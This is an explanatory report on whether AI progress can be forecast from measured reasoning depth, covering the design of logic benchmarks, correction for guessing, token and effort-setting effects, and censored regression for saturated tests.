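# Forecasting Long AI Work from Trends in Reasoning Depth

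## Reasoning depth and the forecast built on it

Inference depth is the number of reasoning steps a problem requires in sequence, each using the result of the last. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solve shallow problems almost perfectly but make more mistakes as depth grows. Newer models tend to hold up at depths where older ones failed. This suggests forecasting AI progress by measuring how deeply each generation of models can reason, fitting a trend, and extending it. The forecast would estimate when AI agents, models that work through a task over many turns using tools such as a code editor, will finish jobs that take a skilled person days or weeks.

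Reasoning depth is appealing partly because it is cheap to test. A program can generate any number of logic puzzles with known answers, whereas finding out how long a large software task takes means paying an expert to do it. But using puzzle results to forecast weeks of work requires many assumptions.

### A small deduction

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, give an example about staff access to computer systems. In plain words, it has four rules:

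1. An employee may use a system if they have approval for it and have completed security training.
2. An employee has approval for a system if the system is on the authorized list and the employee has verified status.
3. An employee who has passed a background check has verified status.
4. An employee with a confirmed identity has passed the background check.

The payroll system and the HR portal are on the authorized list. Alice has completed the training, and her identity has been confirmed. May she use the HR portal?

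Alice's identity is confirmed, so she has passed a background check (rule 4) and therefore has verified status (rule 3). Verified status and the portal's place on the list together give approval (rule 2). Approval and training together give access (rule 1). Each of these inference steps applies one rule to what is already known and produces one new conclusion. No step can start until the previous one has finished, so the inference depth is four.

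Several changes to the example would leave its depth at four. If access also required a staff badge, and the facts included Alice's badge, there would be one more premise. If the training had to be inferred from a course certificate by a fifth rule, there would be five steps in total, but the new step could be done alongside the others. Adding a hundred more authorized systems would only lengthen the text. Rewriting the rules in dense legal prose would make every step harder but add no steps.

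The count depends on which rules are available. With a rule leading straight from confirmed identity to verified status, Alice's case would have depth three. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) discusses a chain of five if-then statements leading from *a* to *f*. A reasoner who can only apply one statement at a time to a known fact needs five steps in a row. If the reasoner may also merge two if-then statements into one, the problem has 42 minimal proofs, and no step appears in all of them. Some of the merging can happen in parallel, so the longest run of dependent steps drops from five to three. Extra rules can make a problem shallower but never deeper, and a depth figure means little without the list of rules used to calculate it.

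### Why depth needs separating from everything else

In most tests, deeper problems are also longer. In the benchmark that Al-Negheimish and colleagues built, depth and text length have a correlation of 0.97, which makes it nearly impossible to tell which causes the errors. They therefore wrote a second set of problems that asks questions of different depths about the same text, which was about 2,600 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Averaged over four open models, accuracy fell from 85.5 percent at depth 0, where the answer is one of the listed facts, to 68 percent at depth 10. Longer text also lowered accuracy, since the same models got 99 percent of depth-0 questions right when the text was only 133 tokens long. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) reports a similar balance on long-document tasks, where moving from the lower to the upper quartile was associated with a loss of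 1.6 points for depth and 1.7 points for length.

Depth also differs from the number of facts a model must combine. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. This question has two "hops" because the model must find the age before it can look for the element. Greenblatt compared such chains with sums of unrelated facts, which a model can recall in any order. Models were better at adding N facts than at following N hops, but the gap was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

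Depth is the length of the longest branch of a derivation, so a problem can also involve much more work than its depth indicates. A typical depth-10 problem in Al-Negheimish and colleagues' main test has 95 rules and 268 facts, because most rules have several conditions and each condition may need its own derivation.

On the difficulty of single steps, Juran and colleagues point to a natural experiment with Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. One variant scrambles the names of the objects and actions but keeps exactly the same structure. Models from before OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, solved up to 62.6 percent of the original version and under 5 percent of the renamed one. The reverse case is *LongCoT*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-designed problems. A leading model can manage each step in isolation, but the best score at the benchmark's release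 was 9.8 percent.

### The accuracy curve and reliable depth

A model's accuracy usually starts high and falls as inference depth increases. Reliable depth is the greatest inference depth at which the model still succeeds on at least a chosen share of attempts, such as 50 or 80 percent, on a given test.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues drew such curves for eight models released between February and April 2026, at depths from 0 to 22. All eight started near 100 percent. Beyond depth 10, several were close to 50 percent, the score expected from guessing on a yes-or-no test. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate to greater depths than the others, but its score fell to 67 percent at depth 20, so its reliable depth on this test is below 20 at an 80 percent threshold.

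The shape of the curve relating success to reasoning depth matters as much as where it ends. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models and found a steady decay, as if each further step multiplied the chance of success by the same fraction. *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found plateaus followed by sudden drops, but its horizontal axis combines depth with the number and kind of logical operators, so the drops may not be as sudden when measured against depth alone. Raising a forecast's success threshold from 50 to 80 percent removes about two thirds of the reliable depth if the decay is steady, but hardly any if the drop is sudden.

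Juran and colleagues built problems with up to 20 unavoidable steps. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 89 percent on the shortest proofs and 10 percent on the longest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 100 percent at every length, so the test gives only a lower bound on its reasoning depth.

### Answering at once and writing the steps out

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token comes from one pass through a fixed stack of layers. In a single-pass answer, which the research literature labels "no-CoT", the model replies at once, and every intermediate conclusion has to fit inside that stack. With written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, the model first writes out intermediate steps. Once "Alice has verified status" is on the page, it is part of the input to every later pass, and the model can continue from there. (A reply of several tokens takes several passes,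 so "single-pass" is slightly loose. The point is that no working appears in the text.)

Kurtulush's *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested three small open models on the same questions with and without written reasoning. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the largest model scored 40 percent when it answered at once and 94 percent with written reasoning. Accuracy without written reasoning fell steadily as questions needed more steps, while accuracy with it stayed roughly level. But those arithmetic problems need only two to eight steps, and the falling curves in Al-Negheimish and colleagues' test come from models that did write out their reasoning, so writing seems to raise the number of steps a model can handle without removing the limit.

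Written reasoning greatly increases the depth models can reach. Among Greenblatt's single-pass results, Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four hops. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers and keep a running total. At an 80 percent threshold, even very large models could not get past six additions when they answered immediately, while GPT-5 reached 2,176 with written reasoning. Additions can in principle happen in parallel, so 2,176 is not strictly an inference depth, but the gap is large enough that single-pass depth and depth with written reasoning need separate trend lines.

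### The forecast as an argument

The forecast ends in a statement about time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where that evaluation group publishes its measurements, defines this as the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI agent is predicted to complete at a given level of reliability. Getting there from a set of depth tests takes five premises:

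1. Researchers can measure reliable depth comparably across models.
2. Reliable depth has grown regularly.
3. The growth will continue.
4. Depth limits the length of work an agent can finish.
5. Tools, memory and divided work do not break that link.

There is no trend to extend unless the first three are true. If only the fourth or fifth is false, the trend may be real but still be of little use for estimating how much work agents can do.

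**Comparable measurement.** Premise 1 can fail in several ways. Depth labels can be inflated. Juran and colleagues found that the "depth 5" problems in FLD×2, a collection of generated problems, contain on average about two steps that every proof must take, compared with 4.7 in another collection, ProofWriter. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) warn in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that a right answer can also come from bad reasoning. Chapra and colleagues found that this was true of 14.5 percent of the correct answers in their test. Padding the prompt can also change the score. Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 percent on two-hop questions by default and 60 percent when Greenblatt added a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question, so at a 50 percent threshold it passes at depth two only with the padding.

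A forecast could still be accurate if the distortion multiplied every model's depth by the same factor, because a growth rate depends only on ratios. Premise 1 is false if the distortion varies from model to model, or if different tests give different growth rates.

**Regular growth.** Growth is regular if the doubling time, the time reliable depth takes to double, stays roughly constant. It would not be regular if most of the gains came from a few jumps. On Sinha and colleagues' running totals, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it answered directly, while R1, the version DeepSeek trained to reason in writing, got past 100. A change of method like that happens once. Newer models can also be worse than their predecessors, as Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on Greenblatt's questions. A trend line fitted to such a record would average over the jumps and declines and predict very little.

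**Continuation.** Premise 3 fails if growth stalls, and for anyone who wants dates, it fails just as badly if growth speeds up. Theory gives little warning of a stall. A 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu limits how many dependent operations a model of a given size can perform in one pass, but Kurtulush calculates that for a small current model the guarantee takes effect only at prompts of around 10^(10^34) tokens. Past data may not help much either. METR notes of its own time-horizon figures that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can put the estimated plateau almost anywhere.

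**From depth to length of work.** A job can be long because it is deep or because there is a lot of it. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier work. This supports premise 4. Sinha and colleagues give another argument for it. If every step has to succeed, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of success at each step, so a small gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the length of task a model can complete. But they assume that accuracy stays constant and that the model never repairs a mistake. In their own experiments, accuracy per turn dropped as errors accumulated, at least in models that answered without written reasoning. If agents usually catch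 their errors, or if they mostly fail at long jobs because they lack knowledge or a sensible plan, then depth is not what limits them and premise 4 is false.

**Tools, memory and divided work.** SWI-Prolog, an ordinary logic interpreter, solves the largest problems in Al-Negheimish and colleagues' test in about half a second. An agent that can translate a problem into code for such a program needs to make few inference steps itself. Memory has a similar effect. One model call could establish that Alice has verified status and save that to a file, and a second call could continue from there, so each needs a depth of only two. If most long work can be handed to tools or split across calls like this, time horizons could keep rising without any increase in reliable depth, and premise 5 would be false. Sinha and colleagues give two reasons for thinking the premise may hold: much reasoning is too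 fuzzy to turn into a program, and a model must already execute reliably to call the right tool.

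## Measuring how deep a model reasons reliably

A model has no single reliable depth, although the forecast's first premise is that researchers can give each model a depth figure and compare it with another model's. The figure depends on the kind of problem, the success threshold, how lucky guesses are treated, how much the model may write, and the effort setting. In one research team's results, the same four models have a reliable depth of eight, four, two or none, depending on how one reads the scores.

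### ProLong

Those results come from ProLong, the test by Al-Negheimish and colleagues that supplied the staff-access example. Its questions are written in Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of facts and rules, and running it checks whether a statement follows from them. ProLong has 2,400 questions, 200 at each even-numbered depth from 0 to 22. A generator starts from the statement to prove, creates a rule for it, then creates rules for that rule's conditions, and continues until at least one branch reaches the chosen depth. Half of the questions have a proof, and in the other half the generator breaks the proof by altering one fact.

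The logic is simple, with no recursion or negation, and each relation has exactly one rule, so a model never has to backtrack. The problems are hard because they are large. A typical depth-22 problem has about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts, filling 62,000 tokens, and the proof uses all of them.

GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16, then fell to 67 percent at depth 20. With 200 questions per depth, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so 67 percent is clearly above the 50 percent expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, but dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance by depth 22. Most of the other six models were near chance beyond depth 10. An earlier abstract from the same team, *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, had reported that every model fell to chance, which differs from the GPT-5.5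 result.

Beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not a proof existed. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable statements but also rejected 97 of the 100 provable ones, for an overall score of about 47 percent. It named the missing fact in only 11 percent of its correct rejections, so few of them came from a completed deduction. GPT-5.5 named the missing fact in 34 of its 84 correct rejections, though the true number could be higher because OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's reasoning.

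ProLong tested eight models, none of them from Google, and the newest came out in late April 2026. It therefore has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5, which *RiskReason* (2026) dates to September. It also has none for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, the top two models in *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test on professional spreadsheets. No later ProLong run seems to have appeared by early December.

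Other tests suggest that somewhat newer models still lose accuracy on longer chains. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered all 24 questions that needed two linked look-ups but only 14 of 21 that needed five. In *ProofGap* (2026), which gives a model eight attempts to fill a gap in a formal proof, Claude Opus 4.8 filled 98.6 percent of the shortest gaps and 65.7 percent of the longest. Neither test measures depth as strictly as ProLong does. GPT-6 Astra may be a larger improvement, since *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much better serial reasoning even in single-pass answers.

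### Correcting for guesses

On a yes-or-no test, a 50 percent threshold is useless because a coin passes it at every depth. The standard remedy, which *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) applies to rates of agreement, rescales the score so that chance becomes 0 and perfection stays at 1:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula comes from assuming that a model solves a share *k* of the problems and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance, and solving for *k* gives the corrected score. GPT-5.5's raw score of 67 percent at depth 20 becomes 34 percent after correction. On ProLong, a corrected score of 50 percent requires a raw score of 75 percent, and a corrected score of 80 percent requires a raw score of 90 percent.

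Without this adjustment, tests with different answer formats are not comparable. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) uses it to combine two-option and three-option questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes another approach, fitting a model from exam design whose curve levels off at the chance score instead of at zero.

The correction works for a model that always answers "unprovable" if half of the questions are provable, because such a model still scores 50 percent. It fails if researchers score only the provable or only the unprovable questions. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about its own test, where always replying "Unknown" would inflate the score on unanswerable questions. One small model in the study scored below chance on a yes-or-no task because many of its answers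 were in the wrong format. Its corrected score would be negative for reasons unrelated to reasoning depth.

Some tests avoid the problem by requiring more than a yes or no. Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked models to judge whether proofs were correct, and scored them with and without requiring an explanation. OpenAI's o3 scored 92 percent on the judgment alone and 82 percent when it also had to explain its answer. The older GPT-4o scored 51 and 23 percent. Yes-or-no scoring inflated the weaker model's score more, so a trend in uncorrected scores can understate progress.

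### Separating depth from text length

Length and depth are so closely correlated in ProLong's main test that a regression can't reliably separate their effects. Al-Negheimish and colleagues fitted one to four open models' results, and it attributed nearly all of the decline to length. The coefficient was −1.48 for length and −0.15 for depth, and the latter was too small to distinguish from zero.

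Their second experiment used 50 programs of depth 10 and asked questions of different depths about the same text. In the staff-access example, this would mean asking whether Alice has verified status as well as whether she may use the portal. Across these 600 questions, the coefficients were −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, both clearly different from zero.

The table gives the four models' average accuracy in both experiments, with the score after correction for guessing in parentheses.

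| Depth | Text grows with depth | Same text at every depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% (98%) | 86% (71%) |
| 2 | 99% (98%) | 83% (67%) |
| 4 | 98% (96%) | 77% (55%) |
| 6 | 90% (79%) | 77% (53%) |
| 8 | 84% (69%) | 75% (49%) |
| 10 | 70% (40%) | 68% (37%) |

At an 80 percent threshold, the raw scores in the first experiment give a reliable depth of eight, and the corrected scores give four. In the second experiment, the raw scores give two. After correction, the models miss the threshold even at depth 0, where they only have to find one fact in the text.

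The shared-text experiment separates depth from text length but not from the total amount of work, because deeper questions also draw on more rules. Shallow questions leave most of the program irrelevant, so the model must ignore distractions that the main test does not contain.

### From step accuracy to depth

A simple formula turns a model's accuracy on single steps into a reliable depth. Let *p* be the probability of getting one step right. If every step has the same, independent chance of error, and the model never corrects a mistake, it completes *N* steps with probability *p* multiplied by itself *N* times, or *p*^*N*. Setting this equal to the success threshold *s* and solving for the number of steps gives the result that Sinha and colleagues derive:

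*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For *p* = 0.987, *H* is about 53 steps at a 50 percent threshold and 8 steps at 90 percent. At 99 percent it is under one step, because the model gets only 98.7 percent of single steps right. *H* is also sensitive to small errors in *p*. If the estimate of 0.987 has a confidence interval from 0.985 to 0.989, *H* at the 50 percent threshold could be anywhere from 46 to 63 steps.

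Both assumptions are doubtful. If a model can notice and repair mistakes, the formula underestimates its depth. If steps become harder as the work goes on, the formula overestimates it. Chapra and colleagues call their use of the formula optimistic because an early mistake corrupts everything after it, but the formula already treats the first mistake as fatal. It would be optimistic if later steps were less likely to succeed even when every earlier step was correct. Sinha and colleagues tested for this by giving models a history with no errors. Smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect.

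ProLong does not fit the formula well. After correction for guessing, GPT-5.5's score at depth 20 implies a *p* of about 0.95. Steady decay at that rate would have brought its raw accuracy down to about 71 percent at depth 16, but its actual accuracy there was still high. One likely reason is that each level of depth in ProLong adds much more than one step of work. The typical number of rules rises from 95 at depth 10 to 1,820 at depth 20, so there are many more chances to make a mistake. *LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma et al., 2025) found yet another curve shape.

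### One model, three depths

The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark by Chapra and colleagues shows how much depends on the task. It has three families of problems, each with 5 to 50 steps:

- **Grid:** the model tracks a three-by-three grid of numbers through rotations, corner swaps and row shifts.
- **Pointers:** the model tracks seven variables, each holding a different digit, through shifts and small sums.
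- **Alliances:** the model tracks friendships and rivalries among ten agents, where each new relationship can imply others.

The team ran five models 40 times at each of ten lengths in each family, for 6,000 trials in total. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek chat model. All are from early 2025 or before, and the team did not test specialized reasoning models such as o1 or DeepSeek-R1, so the absolute figures are out of date. For each model and family, the team then estimated the step accuracy *p* that best matched the results. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model overall, the formula gives these depths:

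| Task | Step accuracy | Depth at 50% | Depth at 90% | Depth at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointers | 0.987 | 53 | 8 | under 1 |
| Grid | 0.929 | 9.4 | 1.4 | under 1 |
| Alliances | 0.863 | 4.7 | under 1 | under 1 |

The same model can reason reliably more than eleven times as deep on one task family as on another. Part of the difference comes from what the benchmark counts as a step. One alliance update can change any of the 45 relationships among ten agents, and working out the consequences may take several inferences in a row. A step in the pointer task usually changes much less.

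The two extreme figures, 53 and 4.7, also lie just outside the range that the team tested. On pointers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored 55 percent at 50 steps, where the test ends. On alliances, it had already dropped to 35 percent at 5 steps, the shortest length, where the formula predicts 48 percent. The formula also fits the grid task loosely. It predicts 48 percent accuracy at 10 steps and under 3 percent at 50, but the model scored 25 and 10 percent. Its accuracy therefore falls below half before step 10, and probably well before the 9.4 steps in the table. Occasional recovery from mistakes, or a mixture of easy and hard problems, could explain why accuracy at 50 steps is higher than predicted.

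Changing the task can also change which model scores best. At 5 steps, the DeepSeek model led on the grid task with 70 percent to Claude's 58, but on the pointer task Claude scored 98 percent and DeepSeek 38. A forecaster who switched from one task to the other between model generations could easily mistake the resulting change in scores for progress.

### How much the model may write

A model that runs out of tokens before answering gets the same final score as one that reasoned badly. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), a limit of 256 tokens created false drops of 30 to 54 points on a logic test, because unfamiliar operators led models to write longer answers. Even a limit of 82,000 tokens can be too low. With that limit, the two Qwen3.5 models in ProLong often ran out of tokens at depth 10, where the problem takes up only about 2,500.

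Researchers differ in how they score unfinished answers. Chapra and colleagues treat them as missing data. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) counts them as wrong, and reports that leaving them out would raise GPT-5's accuracy on binary addition by up to 58 points at some problem sizes. The choice also matters in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026), which gave models lists of comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about two people in the line. With a 24,000-token limit, Qwen3.5-27B was right every time it finished an answer, but in only 87 percent of all cases. Dropping unfinished answers hides a limit on what the model can do within a token budget, and can also remove the hardest problems from the sample.

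A higher token limit might not have helped the strongest models in ProLong. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, well below their limit of 64,000. They mostly stopped early and gave an answer, which was often wrong. It is unknown whether they would have continued at a higher effort setting, because Al-Negheimish and colleagues used "high" wherever that setting existed and did not compare it with others.

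### What the effort setting does

Many current models let the user choose a level of reasoning effort, usually labeled low, medium or high, and the choice can have a large effect. In Jiang and Zhai's test, GPT-5.4 scored 77 percent with reasoning off and 99.9 percent at high effort, averaged over lines of 4 to 1,024 people. Line length measures input size, not inference depth, because a single comparison can sometimes reveal that a person is at one end.

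More reasoning effort does not always improve accuracy. On questions with 2,048 people, high effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 67 to 94 percent with the original wording. On a logically equivalent version with many comparisons reversed ("Bob is behind Amy"), accuracy was 67.5 percent with no reasoning and 65 percent at high effort, though the model used more than 16,000 tokens per question.

*CaveBench* (2026) reports a similar contrast between newer models on questions that require a sequence of six events. GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 59.5 percent at low effort to 74 percent at high effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 15.5 to 21.5 percent at medium effort, then fell to 8 percent at high effort. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports steady gains for the model of the same name, including a rise from 25.3 to 65.6 percent on one set of competition math problems.

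Effort labels do not describe the same quantity across models. In *CaveBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning grew about sevenfold from low to high effort, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's grew about threefold. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) concludes from tests of eight models that effort does not behave like an ordered dial, and recommends that developers disclose what each level controls, including its token budget. Until they do, running two models at high effort is a weak basis for comparing them.

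### What to hold fixed across models

Forecasts need growth rates, and some measurement choices affect these less than they affect the depth figures. If the simple formula holds, the ratio of a newer model's depth to an older model's is ln(*p*₁) / ln(*p*₂), where *p*₁ is the older model's step accuracy and *p*₂ is the newer model's. The threshold *s* cancels out, so depth at 50 percent and depth at 99 percent would have the same doubling time. But when curves stay flat and then drop, as GPT-5.5's does in ProLong, the threshold can affect the growth rate, so researchers need to choose it in advance and apply it after correcting for guesses.

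Even then, a single crossing point can be unstable. Jiang and Zhai simulated repeats of their own experiment to see how often a model would first fall below an 85 percent threshold at the same problem size. GPT-5, whose curve ran close to the threshold, did so half the time, and larger samples barely helped. Because their problem sizes double at each level, a shift of one level looks like a doubling of ability. Testing more closely spaced depths and reporting a range would reduce the risk of mistaking this noise for growth.

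The problem generator, the definition of a step, and the relation between depth and text length have to stay the same for every model. The output limit should be high enough that almost every model finishes, and any unfinished answers should count as failures. A fixed limit can distort trends by holding back models that write longer answers. The fairest test of what a model can do is its best result across several effort settings, reported with the tokens it used.

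Few published results meet these conditions for more than one generation of models. ProLong's eight models came out within two months of each other, and none of them appears in the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark. Each test measures depth at roughly one point in time, but combining their results into a trend would confuse differences between tasks with differences between models.

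## Correcting for tests that models outgrow

Giving every generation of models the same test would keep differences between tasks out of the trend, but models soon outgrow a test whose problems stop at a fixed depth. Once a model passes the deepest level, the test shows only that its reliable depth is at least that level. Statisticians call this a censored measurement because it gives a bound instead of a value. If a forecaster records the bound as a value, growth will appear to slow even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

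### Tests that stopped at five steps

ProofWriter (2021) and PrOntoQA (2023), two collections of generated logic puzzles, both stop at about five steps. Al-Negheimish and colleagues recall that models of the time struggled even within that range. In their 2026 experiment, the four open models, the smallest with only 4 billion parameters, averaged about 98 percent or better up to depth 4. A five-step test would probably no longer separate these models, though equal depths may not be equally hard, since ProLong's problems are in code and ProofWriter's are in English.

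Researchers call this saturation, but they define it differently. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a test as saturated once any model reaches 80 percent, and finds that nearly all reasoning tests from before 2025 are saturated. Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish ceiling saturation, where the top two or three models score around 95 percent, from discriminative saturation, where most models score above 90. They argue that only discriminative saturation makes a test obsolete. DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.5 and 91 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but 49 and 94 percent on one of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proof-writing tasks. Ceiling saturation is already a problem for forecasters, however, because the trend depends on the best models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has already reached the ceiling on Juran and colleagues' problems.

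A saturated test may not have measured depth at all. In NLGraph, models must say whether a path connects two points in a network. An OpenAI model from the early 2020s got at most 83 percent of the hard questions right. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) also required the path itself, and o3-mini still scored 99 percent and DeepSeek-R1 96 percent. But NLGraph grades difficulty by the number of points in the network. Rameshkumar and colleagues instead measured "lookahead", the number of rounds of search needed to find the correct next step, and calculated that the hard questions average at most about 1.8. Their own problem set, DeepRD, has lookaheads of up to 800. The models' accuracy dropped at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200 on networks, and at 16 to 32 when the same structures were written as English if-then statements.

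Whether a model has outgrown a test also depends on whether it can write out its reasoning. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) gave ProofWriter to a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without letting it write out any reasoning. It scored 40 percent, not far above the 33 percent expected from guessing among three answers. A test that models have outgrown when they write out their reasoning may therefore still be useful for measuring the single-pass trend.

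### What a cap does to a trend

Suppose that reliable depth doubles with each of five generations, and that the test stops at depth 10.

| Generation | True reliable depth | Test result | log₂ of the result, if treated as exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | at least 10 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 32 | at least 10 | 3.32 |

The last column counts doublings, so its slope is the growth rate. An ordinary least-squares line through the five values rises by 0.6 doublings per generation, when the true rate is 1, so the doubling time appears to be 1.7 generations. Extending the line to generation 8 gives a reliable depth of about 46, while the true depth would be 256.

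Leaving out the last two generations gives the right slope here, but only because the example has no noise. In real data, a model whose true depth is close to 10 would stay in the sample if it happened to do badly and drop out if it happened to do well. The remaining results would be too low on average, mostly at the recent end of the trend.

A censored regression keeps all five results and uses each for what it shows. It assumes that the logarithm of depth follows a straight line, *a* + *bg* for generation *g*, plus bell-shaped noise with standard deviation *s*. An exact result counts in favor of a line that passes close to it. A result of "at least 10" counts in favor of a line that makes such a result probable:

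P(at least 10) = Φ((*a* + *bg* − 3.32) / *s*)

Here 3.32 is log₂ 10, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The regression finds the values of *a*, *b* and *s* that make all the results together most probable. If *s* is 0.5, a line that doubles once per generation gives "at least 10" a probability of 91 percent in generation 4 and over 99.9 percent in generation 5. The 0.6 line gives 35 and 79 percent and also misses the three exact results, so the regression recovers the true rate of 1.

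Censored regression estimates the growth rate by assuming that the line stays straight. If the true depths in generations 4 and 5 had been 11 and 12, or 50 and 1,000, the test and the regression would have given the same results. The bounds rule out growth too slow to reach depth 10, but they cannot show whether growth slowed or sped up afterward. Capped results therefore cannot establish the forecast's second premise, that growth is regular. METR's time-horizon measurements have a similar limit at around 16 hours.

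### Scores stuck at the bottom

A test that is hard enough for current models may be too hard for their predecessors. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested six models on generated logic problems with depths from 4 to 32. GPT-4o was already close to chance at depth 8, so almost the whole test was too hard for it. On *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a set of grid puzzles similar to Sudoku, models released before late 2024 solved almost nothing. The paper concludes that the ability is entirely new, but models that were steadily improving, yet still not good enough for the easiest puzzles, would have produced the same scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example: the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, although GPT-2 was far more capable.

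A floor result is also a censored measurement, but it gives an upper bound instead of a lower one. If a model fails at the shallowest level of a test that starts at depth 4, its reliable depth is below 4. Recording it as 4 overstates the model's depth and makes later growth look slower. Recording it as 0 makes a doubling time impossible to calculate, because doubling zero gives zero. A censored regression can use "below 4" by calculating the probability that the value falls under the bound. Adding shallower problems is better still, and takes little work if the old models are still available.

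A model that can no longer solve a test's problems can still score above zero by guessing. In Rameshkumar and colleagues' English problems, the model chooses the next step of a proof from *B* possible branches, so random choice succeeds 1/*B* of the time. With two branches, accuracy leveled off near one half however far ahead the model had to look. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy of the models tested, but its answers averaged under ten tokens. The researchers suspect that it guessed more often than the models that tried to work the problem out.

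### False ceilings

Sometimes a model stops improving because of a fault in the test. Output limits are a common cause. The Qwen models ran out of tokens in ProLong, and output limits were also part of the dispute over whether reasoning models fail at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Rameshkumar and colleagues checked for this by reading the recorded reason each response ended. The reasoning models rarely hit the limit, and they tended to write less as lookahead increased. All the models were nearly perfect on unbranched chains when the links appeared in the right order, so the length of the answer did not cause their failures.

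Failures outside the model can have the same effect. When *Pencil Puzzle Bench* ran GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting, 35 percent of requests timed out or hit a server error before returning an answer, so the model's score could not have exceeded 65 percent however well it reasoned. A server error, unlike an exhausted token budget, is a reason to retry the request.

Errors in the answer key lower the highest score a model can get. If 2 percent of the answers are wrong, a perfect reasoner scores 98 percent and never passes a 99 percent threshold, though the same errors barely matter at a 50 percent threshold. They distort a depth trend more if they are more common in deep problems, which are harder for people to check, because measured accuracy then falls with depth for reasons unrelated to the model. Al-Negheimish and colleagues avoided this by checking every label with a Prolog interpreter.

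A curve can also be distorted when the mix of correct answers changes with depth. Huang and colleagues found that in ProofWriter's three-answer version, "Unknown" is the correct answer to 69 percent of questions at depth 0 but only 3 percent at depth 5. A program that always replied "Unknown" would seem to lose its reasoning ability as depth increased. They corrected this by sampling equal numbers of questions with each answer at every depth.

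### Deeper problems on demand

A test generator with adjustable depth can add harder levels before the best models reach the test's upper limit, but extending an old generator may require changes to the program itself. PrOntoQA's original program builds its puzzles from 17 concept names, too few for an unbranched chain of more than 16 steps. Reusing a name for two concepts could make a problem unsolvable or give it two answers. Huang and colleagues replaced the part that builds the chain, enlarged the vocabulary to 624 names and 274 adjectives, and wrote a solver to check each item's answer and depth. Their version has 500 problems at each of eight depths, up to 64.

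Deep problems are also expensive to run. Rameshkumar and colleagues could afford to run the full o3 model at only a few depths, and they generated just 10 problems for each combination of lookahead and branching. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* used 30 problems per depth, so a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

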